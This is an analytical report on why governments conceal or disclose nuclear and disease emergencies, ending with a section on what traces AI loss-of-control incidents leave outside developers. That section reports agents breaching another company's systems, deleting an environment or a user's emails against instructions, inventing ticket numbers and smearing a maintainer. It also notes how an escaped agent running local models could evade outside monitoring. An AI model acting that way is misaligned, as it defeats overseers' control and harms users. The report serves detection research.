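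The clearest evidence of a reactor came from Russia itself. On 26 August its weather service named four isotopes it had detected, which outside experts recognised as fission products. In October an American official, Thomas DiNanno, said a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed. By then Russia had admitted the explosion, the deaths and a brief rise in radiation, but had not publicly confirmed this account.

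### The monitoring stations that went silent

The test ban network includes about 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, seven of them in Russia. Two of the Russian stations, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that they were the closest to the accident, and that a simulation published by Lassina Zerbo, the head of the test ban organisation, suggested any particles were about to reach them. By 13 August three more had stopped. Figures in Arms Control Today's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* support the total of five, with two operating again by 20 August, although some early reports counted four.

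Russian officials blamed communication and network problems. Whether that is believable depends on how often stations fail and whether they fail together, which Arms Control Wonk's *Guest Post* (2019) discussed at the time. If each station were down 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least five of the seven would be down on a given day about once in 170,000 days. A fault in a shared connection would make the coincidence far less surprising, but it would not so easily explain why the two stations nearest the accident failed first and the others three days later.

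Deliberate interference is therefore the more likely explanation, though nobody has proved it. Russia's defence ministry operates the stations and had also run the test, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). Even after admitting the explosion, it had a reason to withhold the data, because the mixture of isotopes in the air can indicate how a reactor was built. But one of the stations that stopped transmitting, Bilibino, is in Russia's far north-east, thousands of kilometres from the White Sea, so its data would have revealed little. The weather service also disclosed the isotopes two weeks later, which undermined any attempt to keep them secret.

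If Russia did switch the stations off, it broke no binding rule. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sharing the data was voluntary, and the test ban treaty has never come into force. The network belongs to an international body, but each country runs the stations on its own soil, so Russia controlled the instruments that were most useful for an accident inside its borders. The ruthenium cloud drifted over other countries, which could measure it with their own instruments.

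### Comparison with Chernobyl

| | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ruthenium, 2017 | Nyonoksa, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health threat abroad | Serious enough for food bans | Negligible | None known |
| Certainty of attribution | Country and type of accident within hours; five possible sites | Region fairly certain within weeks; Mayak very likely by 2019 | Place known from Russia's own announcement; device inferred later |
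| Independent observers | Laboratories in at least three countries on the first day | 176 stations in 29 countries | Few, and no foreign radiation reading clearly linked to the accident |
| Cost of continued denial | High and rising | Low | Low, while full disclosure would have revealed a secret weapon |

The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident on the first day of foreign inquiries, when the Swedes still had five candidate sites. Russia was still denying the 2017 accident in 2019, despite much more detailed evidence from many more laboratories. Neither the number of observers nor the certainty of attribution can explain this difference. A minimum of both is probably necessary, because a government can ignore a single doubtful reading, but extra proof beyond that minimum seems to have added little pressure.

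The consequences of continued denial seem to matter more, and they depend heavily on the threat to people abroad. After Chernobyl, neighbouring governments had to decide whether milk and vegetables were safe, so they needed facts from Moscow and had the backing of angry citizens. In 2017 the authorities that detected the ruthenium correctly told the public it was harmless, so they had a scientific puzzle but little reason for a diplomatic confrontation. Admitting the release would have meant acknowledging an accident at Mayak possibly on the level of Three Mile Island.

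This judgement rests on three cases, which cannot separate the two factors because the release that threatened foreigners was also the one that was damaging to deny. Other differences could matter as much. Outsiders were slower to trace the release in 2017, when IRSN's *Detection of Ruthenium-106 in France and in Europe* (2017) appeared more than a month after the first alert. The evacuation of Pripyat had made Chernobyl hard to conceal at home, and Gorbachev's government may have weighed its reputation differently from Putin's. A better test would be a release that harmed people abroad and that outsiders traced quickly, but that the government still denied for years. One such case would seriously weaken the argument that governments admit releases when denial would damage them.

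Governments sometimes make some kind of admission even when foreigners are not in danger. On 3 December 2026 an explosion killed five workers at Russia's main nuclear weapons research centre, in the closed city of Sarov. Rescheto (2026) reported in *Russia: What really happened at the nuclear research center blast?* that the authorities announced it unusually quickly and blamed a powder charge in a conventional ammunition workshop. Slovakia's nuclear regulator found no rise in radiation at the nearest stations it could access in two international networks, according to Teige (2026) in *Radiation Levels Hold Steady After Deadly Blast in Russia*, though neither network has a station in Sarov. As at Nyonoksa, officials would have struggled to hide the deaths from families and colleagues. Nobody is known to have died at Mayak in 2017, so Rosatom may have faced no such pressure from inside Russia.

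## Why the risk of being found out might change what governments report

Russia denied the ruthenium release after stations in 29 countries had measured it. If the risk of detection deters concealment, it does so earlier, when officials have just learned of an emergency and have to guess whether outsiders will notice. In 2006 Baker and Fidler wrote in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* that WHO's access to unofficial sources reduced governments' incentive to hide outbreaks, and they cited SARS as evidence. SARS is an odd example, because China kept quiet for months while GPHIN and WHO were already looking. The reasoning can still hold under some conditions, which a little arithmetic helps to identify.

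### When reporting costs less than silence

Suppose that a government loses C if it reports an emergency and D if it stays silent and is found out, and that the probability of being found out is p. Its average loss from staying silent is then pD. A government that considers only its own losses reports when C is less than pD.

In a hypothetical country, reporting an outbreak would cost $300 million in lost trade and tourism. If the government stayed silent and was found out, the country would lose another $200 million, or $500 million in total, because importers would no longer trust the health ministry and would keep their bans in place for longer. The government would report if it thought the chance of exposure was above 60%. At 70%, silence would cost $350 million on average, but at 50% it would cost only $250 million.

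The first four of the five premises behind the outside detection claim (trace, watcher, attribution and audience) determine p. It is the product of the four steps' chances of success, each assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. If every chance is 90%, p is about 66%, silence costs $328 million, and the government reports. If the chance of attribution drops to 50%, p falls to 36%, the cost of silence falls to $182 million, and the government stays quiet. It would stay quiet even if the other three steps were certain to succeed, because p would rise only to 50%.

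Halving the cost of reporting, C, has the same effect on a government's decision as doubling the chance of exposure, p. In the example with weak attribution, $150 million of aid for countries that report would reduce C to $150 million, which is less than the $182 million cost of staying silent.

If foreign governments instead halved their bans on every country with an outbreak, whether or not it had reported the outbreak itself, exposure would cost less too. D would halve to $250 million and the average cost of silence would fall to $91 million, so the government would again keep quiet.

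The model also explains how a government can keep denying something that everyone has detected. Even when exposure is certain, a government has reason to report only if C is less than D, and denying the ruthenium release seems to have done Russia little harm.

In practice, C is hard to predict because each foreign government chooses its own restrictions. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop found in *Provoking Barriers* (2017) that close to a quarter of states imposed trade and travel barriers against WHO's advice during the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. How severe a ban is may depend on politics as well as on the disease. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) found that travel bans during COVID-19 were stronger between countries that disagreed politically, while economic ties and distance mattered much less.

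Law enforcement has long lowered C by punishing people less if they report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) added this option to the standard economic model of enforcement. Suppose a factory faces a $1 million fine for a spill and inspectors catch one spill in five, so that a spill costs $200,000 in fines on average. If the regulator charges only $199,000 for self-reported spills, factories have a reason to report them. They also have almost as much reason to avoid spills as before, because a spill still costs them nearly the same. The regulator no longer has to look for the spills that factories report, and the factories pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

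This scheme needs one authority that sets both amounts, and no such authority exists for outbreaks or nuclear releases. WHO can ask other countries for restraint, but tourists stay away whatever it recommends. The scheme also depends on inspections, because no factory would pay $199,000 to confess if the inspectors stopped catching anyone.

### What outsiders infer from silence

Silence can harm a government even before anyone exposes the emergency, if outsiders take the silence as a sign of bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument in 1981, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains it for firms deciding what to tell investors.

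Suppose everyone knows that a health ministry has counted the cases in an outbreak and found none, 10, 100 or 1,000, and that it can prove the figure. A ministry with no cases publishes. Silence now implies at least 10 cases, so a ministry with 10 also publishes, to avoid being suspected of having 100 or 1,000. A ministry with 100 then publishes for the same reason. Only a ministry with 1,000 gains nothing by publishing, and its silence reveals the number anyway. Economists call this process unravelling.

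The pressure on a ministry to disclose depends on its audience knowing that it has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts that rivals could not exploit. In Dye's model, the manager may have no information, and investors cannot tell ignorance from concealment.

In an invented example, a firm is worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and investors think there is a 50% chance that its manager knows the value. Investors will value a silent firm at about 41, because silent firms include both those whose managers don't know the value, which are worth 50 on average, and those whose managers are hiding values below 41. Any manager who knows that the firm is worth less than 41 therefore gains by staying silent. If investors are 90% sure that the manager knows, the cut-off falls to about 24. If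 they are certain, it falls to zero and unravelling works again.

Governments are usually in the position of Dye's manager. On most days a typical country has no emergency to hide, so nobody draws any conclusion from its silence. Outside detection changes this by showing that there is something to explain. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, gives investors some chance of learning whether the manager has received information, but not what it is. The higher that chance, the less bad news the manager withholds. By analogy, outsiders might put pressure on a government before they understand the emergency.

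Like the risk of detection, suspicion can encourage a government to report an outbreak. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, modelled a government with private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and found that not all sanctions discourage reporting. If importers already restrict goods from a silent country because they fear an undetected outbreak, the country protects less of its trade by staying silent and loses little more by admitting the outbreak.

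These models fit governments less well than firms because they usually assume that the informed party's disclosures are true. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023), which extends Dye's first model, allows for false outside news, such as social media rumours, but still assumes that the manager's statements are true. Rosatom and Guangzhou's health officials were not limited to true statements. A government that can issue a false all-clear does not have to choose between admission and suspicious silence, at least until someone can check its statement.

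More outside detection can even reduce voluntary reporting. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer found in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* that a firm discloses less when analysts mostly discover what it already knows, and more when they mostly discover things it does not know. The public is better informed in both cases, so a fall in official outbreak reports would not prove that outside detection had failed.

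Penalties can also have a perverse effect. In *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), the risk of lawsuits for hiding bad news leads firms to disclose good news less often, because silence becomes reassuring. Similarly, if most governments reported emergencies promptly, people would have more reason to trust a government that reported none, and a government that could still hide an emergency would benefit.

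### Victims as monitors

An influential argument in political science holds that the people harmed by violations can monitor for them with little effort. In 1984, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups check on agencies and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because other people do most of the work of monitoring and legislators hear about the violations that upset voters.

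In 2002, Xinyuan Dai applied similar reasoning to treaties. An exporter who loses sales to an illegal tariff notices quickly and complains to its own government, so a trade treaty needs few inspectors. Dai's argument requires that the victims can detect violations easily and that their government shares their interest in stopping them.

Hidden emergencies often fail the first condition. Nobody can feel caesium-137 in the rain, and a traveller who catches a new virus in a hotel is likely to blame ordinary flu. If victims do notice, the harm may already have spread. The second condition can also fail. Britain hesitated to claim compensation for Chernobyl because of its dispute over acid rain. Fire alarms therefore suit trade disputes better than emergencies, where outsiders need trained watchers or instruments to notice the trace in time.

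### Hiding, retaliation and deliberate ignorance

A government that fears exposure can try to make it less likely instead of reporting. In the first example above, where every step has a 90% chance, the government reports because reporting costs $300 million and silence would cost $328 million. Suppose it can spend $20 million on concealment that reduces the chance of attribution to 50%. Silence then costs $202 million, including the concealment, so it becomes cheaper than reporting. The threat of detection has led the government to spend money on secrecy, and outsiders learn less as a result.

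Governments can also obstruct or deter those who might expose them. In Ge's model, publishing information against a government's wishes always harms WHO, because states can restrict its independence or obstruct its investigations. WHO therefore publishes only when it expects other countries' help or bans to contain the outbreak well enough to outweigh that harm. Ge also suggests that WHO is reluctant to criticise border restrictions for fear of retaliation. Individuals are easier to punish than an international agency. Wuhan's police, for example, reprimanded eight people for spreading rumours about COVID-19.

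Officials can also avoid learning about an emergency. Governments have a duty to report only the emergencies they know about, and testing for a disease may mean they have to report unwelcome results. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) argue in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* that countries are unlikely to look for outbreaks they can do little to contain, especially when threatened with sanctions. Donors who pay for laboratories may therefore get less surveillance than they expect.

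In Dye's model, ignorance looks even more attractive, because only a country with poor laboratories can plausibly say that it knew nothing. Cutting the surveillance budget reduces what the ministry knows and makes its silence look more innocent. Harsher penalties for concealment would not solve this, because officials who never looked have concealed nothing. Outside detection helps more, since a foreign laboratory can identify a virus in a traveller even if the home country has tested no one. But a government that chooses ignorance discovers its own emergency late, so the temptation should be weaker for a disease that would soon overwhelm its hospitals.

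### Detectors who say nothing

Even an outside observer with good evidence may keep it secret. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, describe a dilemma for states that catch others breaking international rules. Publishing the evidence could rally other countries against the violator, but it would also reveal how the state obtained it, which would let violators adapt. A government that learns its calls are being intercepted changes its phones, and one that discovers an informer may imprison or kill them.

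In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to stop and punish Pakistan, but withheld the information. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States did publish its evidence of Soviet missiles, with great diplomatic effect. In 1963 the CIA complained in an internal memo that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

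If a state publishes its conclusion without the sensitive details, other governments cannot check the claim, and they have reason to doubt an accuser with its own interests. Carnegie and Carson propose that the state instead show the evidence to a few vetted officials at an international organisation, who check it and publish only their conclusion. They make the same case for nuclear intelligence in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). The organisation needs a reputation for neutrality and a way to keep secrets, though its secrecy need not be perfect. One official told the two researchers that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into the organisation's systems anyway.

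The vault seems better suited to a weapons programme that lasts for years than to an emergency. A vetted conclusion may arrive after people needed to act, and the accused government can deny it without having to answer published evidence. But many methods of detecting emergencies don't need to be kept secret. It is publicly known that European laboratories filter the air, and ProMED publishes its reports openly. The dilemma mainly affects satellites, intercepted messages and informers, which would matter most for an emergency that left no trace in the air or the local news.

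Governments may have reasons for silence besides protecting their sources. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicity can weaken international rules by showing how many states break them and by making each violation seem more threatening to others. A government that supports a rule may therefore choose carefully which violations to expose.

### Evidence that the cost of reporting matters

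To test the model properly, researchers need the costs of reporting to change while other conditions stay much the same. Laxminarayan and colleagues studied a case that came fairly close, meningitis in Africa, using reports to WHO from 54 countries.

After a meningitis outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, more than many could afford, and the Saudi authorities reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was endemic. A government that reported cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. In 1996 an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that cases had crossed an epidemic threshold, which gave governments an incentive to report cases instead of hiding them.

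The researchers measured how the share of countries reporting any cases changed from year to year. Compared with the trend before 1988, an extra 5% of the countries, or about three of the 54, stopped reporting each year under the Saudi rule. Once the vaccine supply began, an extra 6% started reporting each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes. With measles as a comparison, the estimated decline in meningitis reporting shrank to 3.4% a year and was only weakly significant, while the estimated rise was 6.6% a year and highly significant. So the evidence that help encourages reporting is stronger than the evidence that penalties discourage it.

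The countries that stopped reporting were also mostly the ones we would expect from Dye's argument. Reporting fell much less in the 21 countries of the "meningitis belt", where epidemics are common, than elsewhere. Nobody would have believed a sudden claim of no cases from these countries, but a country with a history of small outbreaks could stop reporting without raising suspicion.

Vaccination may instead have ended some small outbreaks while only shrinking the large ones, which would produce the same pattern. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that more countries reported outbreaks after the vaccine supply began, whereas better vaccination should have reduced that number. They acknowledge that an observational study cannot prove the cause.

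Worsnop's 2019 article *Concealing Disease* is the broadest test of whether trade and travel barriers delay outbreak reports. It uses data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to examine whether governments report late because their surveillance is poor or because they do not want to report. It finds that unwillingness contributed to the delays, so better laboratories alone may not remove them. However, researchers cannot observe unwillingness directly and have to infer it from circumstances that make a report costly. Countries in those circumstances may differ in other ways that slow their reports.

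Ge's study comes closer to testing p, the risk of exposure. The reform of the International Health Regulations allowed WHO, if necessary, to publish news of an outbreak without the government's consent, which it had previously needed. Ge reasoned that this would matter most to politically isolated governments, because they expect harsh bans and little help. Concealment had protected them from the bans, but after the reform they risked bans even if they concealed an outbreak, so they had less to lose by reporting it.

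To test this, Ge counted WHO's Disease Outbreak News reports on 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and measured each country's isolation by how far its UN General Assembly votes differed from those of the United States. After the reform, reports on countries isolated from the United States increased relative to reports on other countries. There was no such increase for countries isolated from China or Russia. The result held when Ge controlled for the number of outbreaks recorded in a separate database. It also held when Ge dropped reports that gave no sign of government cooperation, which might have reflected WHO's willingness to publish rather than the government's willingness to report.

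This is the best evidence here that governments respond to the risk of exposure, but it is far from conclusive. Letting each country follow its own changing trend makes the estimated effect more than four times as large as in the simplest version of the analysis. Ge also dates the reform to 2005, two years before the new rules took effect, arguing that SARS had already changed expectations. If so, the increase may partly reflect a new norm of prompt reporting rather than WHO's new power. Reports from countries with a weak rule of law also increased, as we would expect if norms had changed, though isolation still had an effect after Ge accounted for this.

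Kluberg and colleagues found no significant improvement in the timing of public communication after 2007. But the study *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* credits the 2005 Regulations with shortening the interval between ProMED's and WHO's reports. It warns that a sharp drop in that interval in 2003, before governments had adopted the new rules, may have distorted its results.

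### Reporting to get help, or out of routine

Many governments may report emergencies even when they have little fear of being found out. In Ge's model, countries with close ties to rich states report regardless of WHO's powers, because they expect help and few bans, and so expect to benefit overall. The meningitis results fit this, and Laxminarayan and colleagues mention that access to vaccines also improved reporting of yellow fever and of rinderpest, a cattle disease. Governments know that their information is valuable. In 2008 Indonesia demanded access to vaccines in return for sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu.

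Outsiders often cannot tell whether a government expects help or punishment. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), this uncertainty can itself lead to systematic disclosure of bad news. A ministry that promptly reports a serious outbreak may therefore have feared exposure, but it may also have wanted vaccines.

Routine is a more serious rival explanation, because an official who follows it does not calculate at all. A nurse who sees three cases of cholera fills in a form because the law and the nurse's training require it, and the form is passed up to more senior officials. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists working in 19 countries and territories and interviewed 16 of them. Half said a shortage of staff had a high impact on reporting, the most for any barrier,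 and 36% said the same of fear of economic damage. Training and surveillance resources were the enablers most often rated as having a high impact, at 71% each. Only 20% said the same of punishing people who fail to report.

These answers suggest that capacity and routine matter more than deterrence, at least in the offices where reports begin. But the respondents were volunteers recruited through training programmes, so they may have valued training more than most. They were also better placed to judge what happens in a district clinic than in a cabinet meeting about a travel ban. Routine is most likely to fail, and deterrence would matter most, when a report threatens somebody senior.

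Some interviewees did describe concealment. One had investigated a cholera outbreak in a tourist town that did not want to declare it. Another said provincial officials had refused to pass on a doctor's reports of dangerous diseases and dismissed the doctor as incompetent. The national authorities investigated only after the doctor went directly to a personal contact at the health ministry. More respondents rated fear of punishment or blame as having a high impact (43%) than fear of economic damage, so C includes the consequences for the person who reports as well as the country's losses.

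## What traces an AI emergency would leave outside

Outsiders can expose an emergency only if they can observe some trace of it. A reactor fire or an epidemic nearly always leaves one, because the harm is physical and spreads. An AI emergency is an AI failure or misuse serious enough that people outside the developer need to act on it. It may damage a stranger's computer within seconds, or it may leave nothing for outsiders to see.

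One kind of AI emergency is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators cannot promptly stop or correct it. This is most likely to happen with agents, which are AI models that can use tools to run programs, send messages and change files.

### Where the traces would be

The table sorts AI emergencies by what outsiders could observe. The weights mentioned in one row are the numbers, produced by training, that make up a model. The lifespans given for the traces are rough estimates. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation Arcadia Impact, found that the technical literature describes which traces agents can produce but not how long those traces survive.

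| Emergency | Main trace | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system acts on other people's computers | Server and network records, changed files, published code | The victim, its hosting company, network operators | Often weeks or months for records, years for public code |
| A released model misbehaves with users | Conversations, screenshots, lost files | Users and the company running the model | Until somebody deletes them |
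| Large-scale misuse | Break-ins, frauds, fake accounts | Victims, websites and police; the AI company holds the requests | Years for the damage; the link to a model lasts only as long as the company's records |
| An AI system sabotages its developer's research | Altered code and test results | The developer | As long as the developer keeps old versions |
| Somebody steals a model's weights | A large outgoing transfer, and perhaps later a copy in use | The developer, its network provider, the thief | Weeks or months for the transfer record |
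| A developer finds a dangerous capability and keeps quiet | Test results, internal messages | The developer and its staff | Possibly years, but only inside |
| A developer catches a loss of control internally | Activity logs, an incident report | The developer and its staff | As long as the developer chooses |

When an AI system breaks into somebody else's computers, the victim has evidence that the developer cannot withhold. UNECA's *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Like the Swedes in 1986, such a victim can examine its own premises without anyone's permission.

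The victim may still not learn that an AI system was responsible. A security professional told Bollinger's team that the people who defend company networks don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing doesn't help them stop it. They would probably log a rogue agent's attack as an ordinary break-in. Large-scale misuse is just as hard to attribute. A bank can count the fraudulent messages its customers receive, but it usually needs the AI company's records to show which model wrote them and for whom.

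Sometimes outsiders see the effect of an internal failure but not its cause. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, was given a routine repair task and deleted and rebuilt the whole environment it was working in, which caused a 13-hour outage. Outsiders can easily notice an outage, but they can't tell from the outage alone whether an agent, an engineer or a failed machine caused it.

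### Twelve traces, rated

Bollinger and colleagues studied whether open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect AI systems operating outside human control. Their study, published in June 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to list what outsiders could look for. The five researchers spent twelve weeks on it alongside other work, and interviewed 14 practitioners from fields such as AI security, cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigation.

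They considered two scenarios. In one, an agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money, which means dealing with cloud companies and payment systems that keep records. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent drifts away from what the institution wants. Their example is a military supply system that reroutes stores on its own judgement for six months and gives its supervisors reasonable-sounding explanations. Every action is authorised, so there is no break-in to detect, and outsiders might at most notice odd patterns in purchasing records.

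The researchers rated 12 traces for feasibility and for how much each would help detection.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of misbehaviour that users share | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing | Medium | High |
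| Unexpected connections, or copies on other infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Public code and leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Odd sequences of decisions | Medium | Medium |
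| Activity at a pace no human could sustain | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgements that nobody has tested on real emergencies, and some look generous. The high score for excessive thoroughness, for example, is based on interviews with three people. One reasoned that human attackers do the minimum, so a person might disguise a single function in a program, while an autonomous system would disguise all of the code. A victim could notice that, but someone with only public information usually wouldn't have the altered code or know what the system's task was.

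Monitoring traffic to the companies that run AI models also seems less promising than the study suggests. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called it "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". A leading model needs at least 8 to 16 specialised chips to run, and some designs need 72 or more, so a small number of cloud companies run most of them. An agent that relies on such a model has to keep sending it requests, but so do huge numbers of ordinary programs, and Bollinger and colleagues concede that traffic volume is not a reliable signal. They also say the method doesn't require privileged access, but in practice only the cloud company or the operator of a network along the route can see who is connecting. An agent that runs a downloadable model on its operator's own machines sends no such requests and leaves almost nothing for an outside observer to detect.

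The interviewees disagreed about whether technical monitoring could work. A software engineer thought it would be "futile" to search network records for differences between agents and people, since both use the same devices and connections. A security engineer recalled years of attempts to flag abnormal server behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-compiled lists of known attack patterns had worked better, but nobody can compile such a list for a kind of event that has almost never happened.

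Bollinger and colleagues concluded that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control "in real time or with high confidence". The most informative records, such as a model's activity logs, are private, and some AI companies let large customers switch off the logging of their requests. Public information can still reveal anomalies and trends and help make the case for access to the private records. The study ranks the transcript method among its top priorities, but its expert adviser, Tommy Shaffer Shane, is the lead author of the paper behind that method, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. The pessimistic conclusion about open sources is more credible because it limits what the team can claim for its own approach.

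The study appeared shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion and said that nobody had yet confirmed a real loss of control. The intrusion made that statement out of date, but the gap in detection remained. In December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that developers had moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control still lagged behind what the models could do.

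### The Loss of Control Observatory

Public transcripts are the only trace of the 12 that anyone has collected on a large scale for this purpose. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects them through its Loss of Control Observatory. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, paid for the Observatory's prototype.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a program that searches the social network X for posts that mention AI along with deception or a shocked reaction, and that include a picture or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model discards the clearly irrelevant posts. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the rest, including any screenshots, and scores each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence that an AI system acted against its user's or developer's intentions or concealed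 something. Posts that score at least 5 count as credible, and the researchers then merge reports of the same event.

Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 the search collected 3,391,950 posts. Of these, 183,420 passed the first filter and 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same incident left 698 incidents. About three-quarters of them scored 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking Shambaugh for "gatekeeping".

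Other incidents were less elaborate. An agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The chatbot Grok spent months inventing ticket numbers and review queues for a user's suggested edits. Most of the harm was small or repairable, so few of these incidents would count as AI emergencies. The researchers admit that incompetence rather than deception might explain many of the worst ones. They study the incidents as precursors, as aviation authorities study near misses.

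Incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, while the posts passing the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore doesn't fully explain the increase. Wider use of agents might explain it, since several new ones came out in those months, or users might have learned to post better evidence. Nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations took place, so the Observatory cannot calculate how often models misbehave.

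The scoring is also less certain than the exact totals suggest. Two people scored 52 selected posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined scores slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). A test on 52 posts can't rule out that the model wrongly passes three posts in every thousand. Across all 183,420 posts, that rate would produce about 550 false reports, well over half of the 895. The model also belongs to the same family as those whose behaviour some of the posts describe.

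The true number of incidents across all AI use is almost certainly higher than the search found, because professional developers often cannot publish their employer's transcripts, many users would not recognise deception, and the search covers only X, where technology workers are overrepresented. However, users may also forge screenshots or exaggerate. Links to shared conversations are more reliable than screenshots, because the AI company's own website displays the text.

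Later counts are hard to compare with the first ones, and the two sets should not be joined into one trend. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026 and 158 in June, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented this as a peak, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) described both months as records. But the founding paper had counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, more than in July and twice as many as in June. Perhaps the Observatory changed its method in between.

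The Observatory's main advantage is speed. AI incident databases rely heavily on news stories and can take weeks or months to add a case, and the European Union's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. A post on X can reach the Observatory within minutes. Users are also well placed to notice trouble, because a deleted inbox is far more obvious to its owner than Chernobyl's caesium was to the people it rained on. Relying on users' posts works only for models that the public can use, and only when users can see the misbehaviour.

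### Power use, satellite images and cloud bills

A developer cannot easily hide a large data centre. One of Bollinger's interviewees, a specialist in satellite imagery, said that commercial satellites can track the construction of the biggest sites and that companies often announce their chip purchases. An analyst can use a site's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines to estimate how many chips it could run, and its electricity use to estimate how many are running. Such evidence could reveal an undeclared state programme. Satellite images also remain in archives for years.

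A data center's electricity consumption doesn't show what its chips are calculating. Training a new model, answering customers' questions and running an agent that is ignoring its instructions all use the same kinds of chip, which turn electricity into heat whatever the work is for. An AI system that sabotages a research project may not change the site's consumption at all, because the planned calculations still run and only their results are wrong.

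An escaped agent would also use too little power to be detected from outside. If it ran on 72 chips, each using 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, it would draw 108 kilowatts, about a thousandth of the consumption of a 100-megawatt data centre. Normal changes in customer demand within a single hour would hide it.

A sudden fall in power use would be easier to notice but no easier to interpret. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that by late September 2026 OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. Such a pause might reduce a data centre's power use, or have no effect if the company used the chips for other work. The scheduled end of a training run or a broken electrical transformer would cause the same dip. Outsiders who already knew that something had gone wrong could use power data to check a company's claim that it had stopped training, but they could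 hardly discover the problem that way.

Cloud bills are more specific, because they link computing to an account. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate five million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, at a cost of about $75. This would add about $2,250 to a monthly bill, which might alarm a student whose account the agent was using, but a large company would probably never notice it. Only the customer and the cloud company see the bill, and neither has any obvious reason to publish it.

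### Emergencies that stay inside

A developer's employees are often the only source that can distinguish an internal emergency from ordinary work. An engineer knows whether training was paused for maintenance or because a model had tried to copy itself. The engineer will still know this if the logs are deleted, but may lose their job for sharing it, and an accusation supported by documents is much stronger than one based on memory. Bollinger and colleagues list staff departures and public statements of concern among the signs to watch for. An unexplained resignation is weak evidence, since people leave technology companies all the time.

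Theft of a model's weights is especially hard to see from outside, because copying them leaves the originals in place. Outsiders would find out if the thief published the model or sold access to it, but not if a government used its copy in secret. Outsiders might discover sabotaged research only much later, when a released model behaved worse than its published safety tests had predicted, and even then careless testing would be the more natural explanation.

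News of a dangerous capability can leak through carelessness. In March 2026 Anthropic left material about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, in an unsecured data store. Outsiders learned of the model, its abilities and the company's internal risk assessment weeks before any official announcement. They needed no special skills or access to find the material, but they can't count on such a mistake happening again.

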